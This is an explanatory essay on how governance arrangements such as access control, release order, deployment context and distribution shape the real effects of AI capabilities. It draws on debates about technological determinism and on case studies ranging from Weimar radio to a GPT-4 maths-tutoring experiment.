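# How far governance can change the effects of an AI capability

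## What lies between an AI capability and its effects?

In AI governance, a capability is something an AI system can do under test conditions when someone tries to get it to do it. Finding a security flaw in a program is a capability, and so is explaining fractions to a ten-year-old. A capability's realised impact is the benefits and harms that follow in the world once it exists, such as money stolen through the flaw or a better result in the child's next exam.

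Capabilities are easier to measure than impacts but are an unreliable guide to them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review drawing on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. For example, the software company Epic made a hospital tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

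The same uncertainty applies to dangerous capabilities. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses that 60% as the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large firms. The paper also calculates the rate by multiplying published estimates for each phase of a ransomware attack, which gives 8.4%. It leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question.

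### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain of five stages between an AI capability and its impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. The first stage is development, when a company builds a general-purpose model that can write such messages. The second is diffusion, when the model becomes available to various users, including the criminal. The third is use, when the criminal has the model write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The fourth is initial harm, which occurs if one of the messages works and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files. The last stage is impact. The criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

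Any stage can occur without the next. For example, a message can go unread, or stolen files can be worthless. Bernardi and colleagues allow for this in their definition of initial harm, which is roughly an event that would *by default* leave someone worse off or violate someone's rights. They include "by default" because someone could still step in afterwards and prevent the damage. "Use" includes accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and it may not involve a user at all in some cases where people lose control of an AI system.

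People can intervene before each stage. Bernardi and colleagues call the first two kinds of intervention capability-modifying, because they change which capabilities exist and who can access them. The other three are forms of adaptation, which takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage at later stages. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

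| Intervention | What it changes | Example for spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Which capabilities exist | Train the model to refuse more harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Who gets the capability, and how | Offer the model only through the company's own servers, and cut off customers who break the rules |
| Avoidance | How much harmful use occurs | Make the names and contact details of staff harder to find |
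| Defence | How often harmful use succeeds | Train staff to spot phishing, and let very few of them open the most sensitive files |
| Remedy | How much damage a success does | Keep some false documents on the servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen |

Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance. A court sentences the criminal after the harm, but the threat of a sentence deters people who are still deciding whether to attempt a crime.

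They argue for more adaptation partly because the first two kinds of intervention don't cover every model. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from a model if they have its trained parameters. A trained and suspicious workforce offers some protection whichever model generated the message. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms, and most of their examples come from older, non-AI risks. Attempts to measure a society's capacity to cope, such as the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), are recent.

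A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on the management of AI risks, objects that chains of this sort make harm seem to flow down from a model, when technical, organisational and social conditions produce it together. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina. The authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but nearly 1,400 people had died through a combination of the storm, the levee, depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure. This is a fair warning against looking for every remedy inside the model, but it has less force against the chain in Bernardi and colleagues, where three of the five points of intervention lie outside the model. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend starting from a particular use, harm or impact and then working out the other steps, which is close to what the essay recommends.

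### Four levers

A governance lever is an arrangement that people can change and that, when changed, alters the actual impact of a given capability. The four kinds that matter most here each act at a particular point on the chain between a capability and its effects.

Access control affects diffusion through rules or technical barriers that limit who may use a model and for what. For example, a company might check customers' identities before letting them use a model that finds security flaws. At the other extreme, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

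Release order, the sequence in which groups receive a capability, also affects diffusion, but through timing. Suppose the programmers who maintain a web browser get the flaw-finding model a month before the public and spend that month fixing the flaws it finds. When everyone else gets the same model, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit.

Deployment context, meaning the users, institution, permissions, workflow and safeguards around a system in use, matters later, at the stages of use and initial harm. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) describes part of this context as the system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives email as an example. A system that can write a good email still cannot send it without access to email infrastructure.

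The last lever acts on impact. It is the distributional arrangement, meaning the ownership, taxes, transfers and labour rules that determine who receives the gains and who bears the losses. Bernardi and colleagues point out that people who lose their jobs to AI could in principle receive more in compensation than they used to earn. They would then be financially better off, even though the technology and the job losses were the same.

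A little notation helps to keep these apart. Write *I* for realised impact, *C* for the capability, *A* for access control, *R* for release order, *X* for deployment context and *D* for the distributional arrangement. Then

*I* = *f*(*C*; *A*, *R*, *X*, *D*).

The assumption of a fixed mapping is that a capability has the same impact whatever the arrangements around it, so the four letters after the semicolon drop out and *I* = *f*(*C*). Few people would defend this explicitly, but anyone who forecasts harm directly from a test score relies on something like it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against confusing capability with productivity, welfare or social value, and links the confusion to technological determinism, broadly the idea that technology determines what happens to society.

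The distinction already matters inside AI companies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticize the companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for *C* when they should limit risk. Anterola and colleagues find a partial exception in Google DeepMind, whose threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

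### A toy case

In this invented example, 1,000 people want to use a particular AI model to break into hospital computers, and each one who has access to it makes one attempt. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time before hospitals harden their defences and 2% afterwards. The expected number of break-ins is the number of attackers with access multiplied by the success rate.

| | Before hardening (10%) | After hardening (2%) |
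|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attackers have access | 100 | 20 |
| 1% of them (10 attackers) have access | 1 | 0.2 |

The model is the same in all four cells, but the worst cell has 500 times as many expected break-ins as the best. Restricting access divides the number of break-ins by 100, and hardening divides it by five. Because these effects multiply, the number of break-ins each measure prevents depends on the other. Hardening prevents 80 break-ins when everyone has access, but fewer than one when only ten attackers do. A hospital therefore has little reason to spend money on its defences while the restriction holds. If the model then leaks, expected break-ins rise from 1 to 100 where hospitals have done nothing, and from 0.2 to 20 where they have hardened their defences.

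A release order is a path through the table. A developer can start in the bottom left cell, with few users and weak defences, wait for the hospitals to strengthen their defences, and only then open access to everyone. This path ends at 20 instead of 100. It requires enough time between when a dangerous capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available, an interval known as the adaptation buffer.

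The example overstates the benefit of access control in two ways. It treats all attackers as alike, but identity checks stop amateurs more easily than professionals, who can use front companies or stolen accounts. If the ten who slip through are skilled enough to succeed half the time, they manage five break-ins rather than one. The example also ignores what attackers can do without the model. If 1% of unaided attempts succeed, restricted access before hardening leaves about 11 break-ins, one from the ten attackers with the model and ten from the 990 without it. The restriction removes nearly all of the harm that the model adds, but total break-ins fall only from 100 to 11. This is why Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline without AI.

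Working risk models use similar factors. Murray and colleagues combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Anterola and colleagues multiply attempts, success probability, harm and a factor for the conditions of release. For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, they estimate the additional expected harm from cybercrime at $67.9 billion a year if the developer offers it to the public through its own servers. The estimate doubles to $135.8 billion if the developer releases the weights, since users can then remove the safeguards and build the model into their own tools. It falls to $0.32 billion if the developer restricts the model to vetted customers.

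The highest result for this single capability is more than four hundred times the lowest, but that spread is not a measurement. It largely reflects the range of scaling factors used, which Anterola and colleagues describe as their own uncited priors. The calculation is more useful for setting a target. On their central figures, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year. Auditors could then test whether identity checks, monitoring and protection against theft achieve that.

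### Benefits travel the same way

Good effects also depend on several steps. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a guide for people who build AI tools in poorer countries, separates four questions: whether the system performs as intended, whether people take it up and keep using it, whether it changes what they think or do, and whether their lives improve. A system that answers perfectly helps no one if nobody uses it, and students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning anything.

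A barrier on the chain can therefore stop benefits as well as harms. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing knowledge of virology from a model, which might hinder a would-be bioterrorist but might equally hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

If the toy case also includes 1,000 hospital security staff who would use the model to find and repair flaws, a rule that admits 1% of everyone leaves ten attackers and ten defenders. A rule that admits 1% of attackers and 90% of defenders also leaves ten attackers, but it leaves 900 defenders and so keeps most of the benefit. The first rule may even defeat its own purpose, because hospitals whose staff cannot use the model will take longer to secure their systems. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they set the defensive benefits of AI to zero, so their model leaves out the harm from excluding defenders.

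### What a lever has to do

An arrangement is of little use for governing a capability's effects unless changing it would change those effects, someone is able to change it, and the change would last long enough to matter.

The result of the first test always depends on the particular impact. Taxes and transfers can help people who lose their jobs a great deal, but they do almost nothing for a hospital under attack. An access rule may also fail the test if the people it shuts out can get an equally good model elsewhere.

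The second test is who has the power to intervene, which can change. A developer chooses whether to publish a model's weights. Once it has published them, it cannot recall them, as Bengio and colleagues note, and neither it nor a government can restrict access to that model as they could before.

The third test is whether a restriction lasts long enough, and some have failed it quickly. Meta at first gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but Bernardi and colleagues report that someone leaked it online within a week. The delay needed depends on what people have to do in that time. A month is ample if hospitals can install a repair in a week, but of little use if they have to replace equipment they meant to keep for ten years.

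## Is it technological determinism to treat those effects as fixed?

Critics often accuse people who forecast the effects of AI of technological determinism. The term covers two claims. The first is that technologies develop by their own logic and arrive regardless of what anyone decides. The second is that a technology, once it exists, determines what happens to society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines strong determinism as the combination of both claims. Weak determinism accepts that society also shapes technology, but still treats technology as the stronger influence.

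A person can believe that a technology will arrive whatever governments do without believing that its effects are fixed, or the reverse. Suppose that physicists would have discovered nuclear fission by about 1940 whatever governments did. France still chose to get most of its electricity from fission, and Italy chose to shut its reactors down, so the discovery did not fix what followed. Conversely, a government can decide whether to build nuclear weapons, but any government that has them may need a strict chain of command to control them. The assumption of a fixed mapping is only about effects, so evidence that AI capabilities will keep arriving does not support it.

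### Do machines make history?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) considered the two claims separately. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist.

Heilbroner believed that technology follows a single path, at least in societies that pursue it. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Technology also rarely leaps ahead; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. And scientists can predict roughly what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. Heilbroner attributed this order to the limits of knowledge and manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled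 to make a piston fit its cylinder, and steam could not transform industry until other firms had learned to make machine tools.

Heilbroner called this a plausible case, not a proof. Simultaneous discovery suggests only that some inventions become easy to find once others exist, not that technology must follow a single path. Societies can still differ in how hard they look for those inventions. Heilbroner pointed out that interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. The start-up Mechanize has nevertheless made a similar argument about the automation of work by AI.

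Heilbroner was more guarded about effects. A steam-mill needs workers who come to one site and work when the machinery runs, and managers to coordinate them. A hand-mill suits craftsmen who work at home when they like. The machine therefore determines much of working life. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, and Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He expected the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but would not predict whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. He called this view "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. It holds that a capability narrows the range of possible effects but leaves open who owns the machine and takes the profit.

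Heilbroner also limited determinism to certain periods of history. He argued that technology seems like an outside force when markets drive technical change quickly and the institutions for controlling it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. So even in this classic defence of determinism, he treated the power of technology as something people could reduce.

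### What counts as determinism?

Later scholars disagreed about what counts as technological determinism. The political scientist Bruce Bimber (1990) distinguished three meanings in an article on Marx. On the normative account, people lose control of technology because they have let efficiency and productivity replace ethical and political judgement. On the unintended-consequences account, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw. On the nomological account, technology causes social change with the regularity of a law of nature, whatever anyone wants.

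Bimber reserved the word "determinism" for the nomological account. A society that has adopted bad norms can adopt others, and unforeseen effects need not be inevitable. According to a review of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, he also thought that no theory of history that met this standard would be plausible, and wanted to drop the word from debates about technology's consequences. The reviewer treats Heilbroner as a typical nomological thinker. That description fits Heilbroner's view that invention follows a single path much better than it fits his soft determinism about society.

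Sally Wyatt's *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) focuses more on how people use the idea. It distinguishes four kinds of technological determinism, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justificatory | People use determinism to defend a decision | A manager tells staff that AI leaves no choice but to cut jobs |
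| Descriptive | Scholars record determinism in what others say, and usually reject it as an explanation | A sociologist collects such speeches by managers |
| Methodological | Researchers start from the available technology when they explain a society | A historian begins a study of a port with the shipping container |
| Normative | A technology has grown so large and complex that it has slipped out of political control | A health service cannot drop a program on which every hospital depends |

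The historian can start an explanation with the container without having to accept that the port had only one possible future, so the manager's speech can be false even if the historian's method is sound.

### Politics, momentum and bicycles

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), distinguished technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that merely favour one. His example of the first kind was the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that its owners need a centralised chain of command. Solar power may favour a decentralised society, but a centralised one can use it too.

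He also described a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money, a story Leach (2026) retells in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The machine was expensive to buy but made harvesting fast and cheap for large farms, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. An organisation representing farm workers sued the university, and many people dismissed the machine's opponents as enemies of progress. But harvesting by machine did not rule out compensating the workers, and a smaller, cheaper machine might have spared more of the small farms.

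Winner thought people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix their choices. The historian Thomas Hughes developed a similar idea, which he called "technological momentum". He argued that society can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but that a large, mature system does more to shape society. One of his cases was the German chemical firm BASF, which learned to make ammonia under high pressure before the First World War. After the war its engineers applied the same skills to new products, including petrol made from coal. By 1933 its successor IG Farben had invested so heavily in this petrol, which could not compete with cheap oil, that it had strong reasons to accept a guaranteed price from the Nazi government.

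Railways also became harder to change as they grew. In Britain, as Jedlička recounts, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over track width. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Choosing a width is easy before anyone has laid track, but changing it later is very expensive. If Hughes is right, the claim that a technology's effects are fixed can be largely false in its first years and much closer to true a few decades later.

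The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker rejected both claims. In "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" (1984) they argued that different groups see different things in the same object, and that a design becomes standard when the groups stop disagreeing about it. Young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was daring, while many women and older riders feared it would throw them over the handlebars. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it started winning. This is good evidence that no single logic led to the modern bicycle. But the tyre was faster, and the racers would not have adopted it otherwise.

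### Three readings of a fixed mapping

When someone writes *I* = *f*(*C*), or reasons as if impact depended on capability alone, they may mean one of three things.

People who treat the effects as fixed may be taking a shortcut. A researcher who tries ten models on the same simulated network keeps its defences constant to see what difference the model makes. Access, release order, deployment context and distribution still affect the result, but the researcher has set each to one value and stopped mentioning it. This is ordinary experimental practice. It misleads when someone applies the result where the values differ, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool. It also misleads when those values change along with the capability. If a developer puts much tighter safeguards on its stronger models, harm could fall as capability rises, while a curve that assumes constant safeguards would show harm rising.

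Someone who treats the effects as fixed may be making a forecast that assumes present policy. Budget offices routinely project deficits under current law without denying that parliament can raise taxes. Similarly, the forecast is that a capability will lead to a certain impact if current arrangements stay as they are. Readers often forget the "if". The condition may also be unrealistic, because people who see harm coming tend to react. If hospitals respond to a forecast of 100 break-ins by hardening their defences, and only 20 happen, the forecast was very useful even though the number was wrong, because it prompted the hospitals to act.

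The remaining possibility is that people who treat the effects as fixed think no available arrangement would change the capability's impact. Only this view is determinism about effects. It is hard to defend as a general doctrine, since one arrangement that changes a capability's impact refutes it for that capability. It could still be true of a particular capability. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for instance, concerns technologies that would devastate civilisation under anything like present institutions. But someone has to show this for each capability, and a high test score does not show it.

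On a related view, such as Allan Dafoe's theory of economic and military competition, ways to change the effects exist, but nobody can use them without being overtaken by rivals. If so, rivalry fixes the outcome, and a binding agreement between the rivals could change it.

It is often unclear whether a forecaster treats an AI capability's effects as fixed. The simplest way to find out is to ask what the forecast would be if hospitals had better defences, or if only vetted customers could use the model. A forecaster who gives a different number is not a determinist about effects.

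### Do capability thresholds assume fixed effects?

AI companies' safety frameworks can look like fixed mappings, because a company describes a dangerous capability and commits to stricter protection once a model has it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

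Murray and colleagues argue that thresholds should limit risk instead. This is a fair criticism of where companies draw the line, but it does not make the frameworks deterministic, because the thresholds exist to trigger safeguards. If capability alone fixed the impact, safeguards would be pointless and the company's only decision would be whether to build the model. Anthropic used the threshold as a reason for caution rather than a prediction of harm when it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

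The main weakness of a threshold is that it assumes particular arrangements, such as who has access to the model and how well targets are defended. In the earlier example, 1,000 people want to break into hospital computers. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most 20 expected break-ins and tests each model against hospitals that have not hardened their defences. If all 1,000 people have access and no hospital has hardened, the highest tolerable success rate is 2%. Hardening divides real success rates by five, so the developer can then tolerate a test score of 10%. If only ten attackers have access, even a model that always succeeds causes only ten break-ins, so the developer can tolerate any score.

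A developer that keeps the threshold at 2% after the hospitals have strengthened their defences will restrict models unnecessarily, but raising it to 10% because hospitals have promised to strengthen them will lead to 100 break-ins if they don't. The developer should therefore state the assumptions about access and defences behind its threshold, and revise the threshold when they change.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find determinism in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which set a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. They object that the threshold equates scale with danger and plays down what happens after deployment. But crossing it mainly meant that a developer had to report to the government on its training and safety tests. An official can use computing power to decide whom to question without believing that it determines harm.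 This shortcut becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also see a "subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act, because it sorts systems into risk categories in advance. They are right that a system in a low-risk category can do harm in a use nobody foresaw. But the Act attaches different duties to different categories, which would make no sense if the duties had no effect on harm. They propose monitoring systems continuously and reclassifying them as evidence comes in, which would remove the rigidity while keeping the categories.

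### Who says that AI is inevitable?

Talk of inevitability is easy to find in politics. Leach coded statements from 15 hours of testimony at six hearings on AI oversight, which a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The recurring themes were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach chose the quotations and gives no frequencies, so the study shows that people said such things but not how often. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings, because Leach says in one place that ten of sixteen participants came from industry and in another that there were 21 witnesses.

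Most of the statements that Leach quotes under "inevitable" are about the technology's arrival, and several of the speakers clearly thought its effects could still be changed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted giving society time to come to grips with the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out the option of not building the system. But the contrast matters only if the order in which systems are released changes their impact. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which amounts to asking it to govern the contexts in which AI is deployed.

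Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, doubted that a pause in AI development would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law officers around. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. That is hard to reconcile with the licensing regime for advanced AI that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed less than two months later. Leach has a stronger point about the pause itself. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public call for one, and Blumenthal set the idea aside as unrealistic. Believing that a technology will arrive can lead a legislator to rule out one policy while still pursuing others.

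Researchers also find determinism in warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI far beyond human ability to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene
- the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which wants development to go faster
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised groups

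Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science and the room it leaves for human agency, and found all three deterministic. Three texts are a small basis for conclusions about three movements, and they call their analysis a snapshot. The bigger problem is the classification. MIRI asks for an international "off switch", and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems. Both describe what will happen unless people act, so neither treats the outcome as fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better criticism when they say that each camp trusts too few remedies. Andreessen, for example, trusts markets and dismisses almost everything else. He may well be wrong about which remedies work, but that is different from believing that people can't change the outcome.

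Jedlička makes a similar criticism of two scenarios of gradual catastrophe. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In the scenario of Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Jedlička objects that in both scenarios feedback always makes things worse and the public is strangely passive. By contrast, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

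Jedlička grants that both scenarios mention governance levers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the course of current trends and incentives. These are forecasts that assume present policy. The remaining objection is to that assumption, since it is odd to let technology change for decades while public attitudes stay the same. Jedlička's own case is theoretical, though, and Jedlička assigns no probabilities. It relies on historical analogies, which Jedlička offers only as aids to thought and which don't all support the same conclusion. By Jedlička's account, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so resistance is likely but may not change much.

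### Can belief in inevitability make it true?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses more than a century of predictions to trace the belief that AI must transform society. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal production that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made bad predictions too. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off, fitted a curve to data from the early 2000s and expected internet use to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

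In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added competition to the argument. He wrote that machines more intelligent than people would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a more general point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people think it does.

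This is plausible, but a history of ideas cannot measure how strong the effect is. Companies also build AI because it is profitable, and would do so even if they thought it entirely optional. Fisher and Severini's two camps, "transformationalists" and "skeptics", are deliberate simplifications. Their text dates from January 2025, and progress since then has weakened some of its sceptical arguments, such as the suggestion that systems trained on human behaviour will merely replicate it.

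A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by anticipating very advanced AI rather than by the AI itself. Fear of the technology might produce a movement strong enough to stop it. Neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating predictions support the claim that the effects are fixed, because in both cases what people believe and do changes the outcome.

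### When context explains too much

Determinism went out of fashion among scholars of technology long ago. Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, cites Winner's 2001 observation that much of the literature set out to discredit it. The danger then is overcorrecting, so that context decides everything and *C* drops out of the formula. In 1993, Winner had accused social constructivists such as Pinch and Bijker of something similar. He complained that they explained in detail how people came to make a technology but had little to say about how it then affected people, including those with no voice in its design.

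The hospital example shows what goes wrong. Compare the original model with a weaker one that succeeds a tenth as often.

| Expected break-ins | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, no hardening | 10 | 100 |
| Open access, hardening | 2 | 20 |
| Restricted access, no hardening | 0.1 | 1 |
| Restricted access, hardening | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The weaker model under the worst arrangement does fifty times as much harm as the stronger model under the best one. But in every row, the stronger model does ten times as much harm as the weaker one. A government that looks only at context will miss that difference and will not notice that last year's defences are no longer good enough.

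Paragas and Lin's *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* places technological and social determinism on a continuum instead of treating them as opposites. Capabilities probably fall at different points on it. A tutoring system depends on a teacher who makes time for it and a pupil who wants to learn, whereas a program that exploits a security flaw needs little more than an unpatched computer.

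Practical advice can also neglect capability. Oldenburg and Papyshev want policymakers to judge AI mainly by its observed consequences, through pilot projects, incident records and better means of redress. One objection is that some catastrophes would leave no chance to correct the policy afterwards. They reply that their approach allows for foresight, and point to the US nuclear regulator, which updated its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also models the probability of accidents. They leave open whether AI resembles nuclear power in this respect. If it does, the comparison supports testing capabilities early, because nuclear engineers work out what a reactor could do before anyone switches it on. A capability test is often the best evidence available about an AI system before it has users, and a regulator who disregards it will learn of some harms only after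 they have happened.

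## Does the same technology have different effects in different settings?

To measure how much a setting matters, researchers need to keep a technology the same while its setting changes, which seldom happens by itself. Schools and hospitals that adopt a new tool early often have more money and better staff, so their good results may have little to do with how they use it. Two studies of older technology come close to the comparison researchers need, because a change of government or ownership put new people in charge of much the same equipment. With AI, researchers have begun to run their own experiments, mostly in schools and clinics.

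### German radio before and after 1933

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the German government used radio to broadcast political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. His party then used the same transmitters to campaign for the election on 5 March.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues studied radio's effect on voters. Radio owners may have differed from their neighbours in many other ways, so the researchers compared places by how well they could receive broadcasts, which they calculated from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. From 1929, when the pro-government news began, Nazi support grew more slowly where reception was good. This effect reversed in the campaign of early 1933, within five weeks of Hitler taking office.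 Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and incited people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Places with good reception were not a random sample of Germany, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. The last campaign also took place amid violence against the Nazis' opponents, but that would distort the comparison only if the violence differed between places with good and poor reception. Still, nothing about the equipment easily explains the reversal.

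The effect also depended on listeners' existing attitudes. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had long been strong, and they backfired where it had been weak. A government could replace the programmes in a few weeks, but it had to start with the attitudes its audience already held.

### Computers under American management

American productivity growth accelerated after 1995, while Europe's slowed. Much of the American improvement came from industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) investigated whether the advantage came from America's larger market and lighter regulation or from how American firms were run. They studied American-owned workplaces in Britain, which faced the same laws and customers as other workplaces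 there.

Bloom and colleagues' British data contain 21,746 yearly observations of workplaces from 1995 to 2003, excluding finance. About 8% of the workplaces belonged to American multinationals, 31% to other multinationals and the rest to purely British firms. In the industries that used computers most, a 10% increase in computer capital per worker was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker in American-owned workplaces, but only about 0.1% more in other workplaces. In the remaining industries, the difference was not significant. They calculated that a gap of this size could account for about half of America's lead over Europe in productivity growth.

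To check whether American firms had simply bought British workplaces that already used computers well, the economists examined workplaces that changed hands. Those bought by American firms had shown no unusual return on their computers before the takeover. They developed one afterwards, but only in the second and third years, which suggests that the new owners had to reorganise the work first. Workplaces bought by other multinationals showed no such change. This is the most informative part of the study, but it also has the thinnest evidence. There are only 261 observations from before the takeovers, and the difference between before and after is only marginally significant.

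The economists then matched data on computer use and company accounts to a survey of management at 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers scored how each firm hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people, without telling the managers they were being scored. When the economists controlled for these scores, the American advantage fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Banking is an example of why such practices might matter. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, and desktop computers let branch staff sell mortgages and insurance, but banks gained little from either until they retrained staff and changed their jobs.

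Nobody assigned owners or managers to these firms at random, and the survey took place in 2006, near the end of the period it was meant to explain. Something else that American firms have in common could account for part of the result, but it would have to raise the return on computers in particular, because American firms did not get unusual returns from their other equipment or materials.

### One model, two maths tutors

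A researcher can change the setting in which an AI model is used without changing the model. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment that did this in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The experiment used GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year and is far weaker than current models.

The students attended four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had its books and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with longer instructions. These included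 the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes that teachers expected, and a direction to give hints but not the answer.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores, so its safeguards prevented nearly all of the harm but did not measurably improve learning. Students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so a school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm.

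The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked it the same thing, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users might have done badly on the exam because they learned its mistakes, or because they copied its answers without doing the work. Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause, since the model's errors on a practice problem barely predicted how its users did on the matching exam question.

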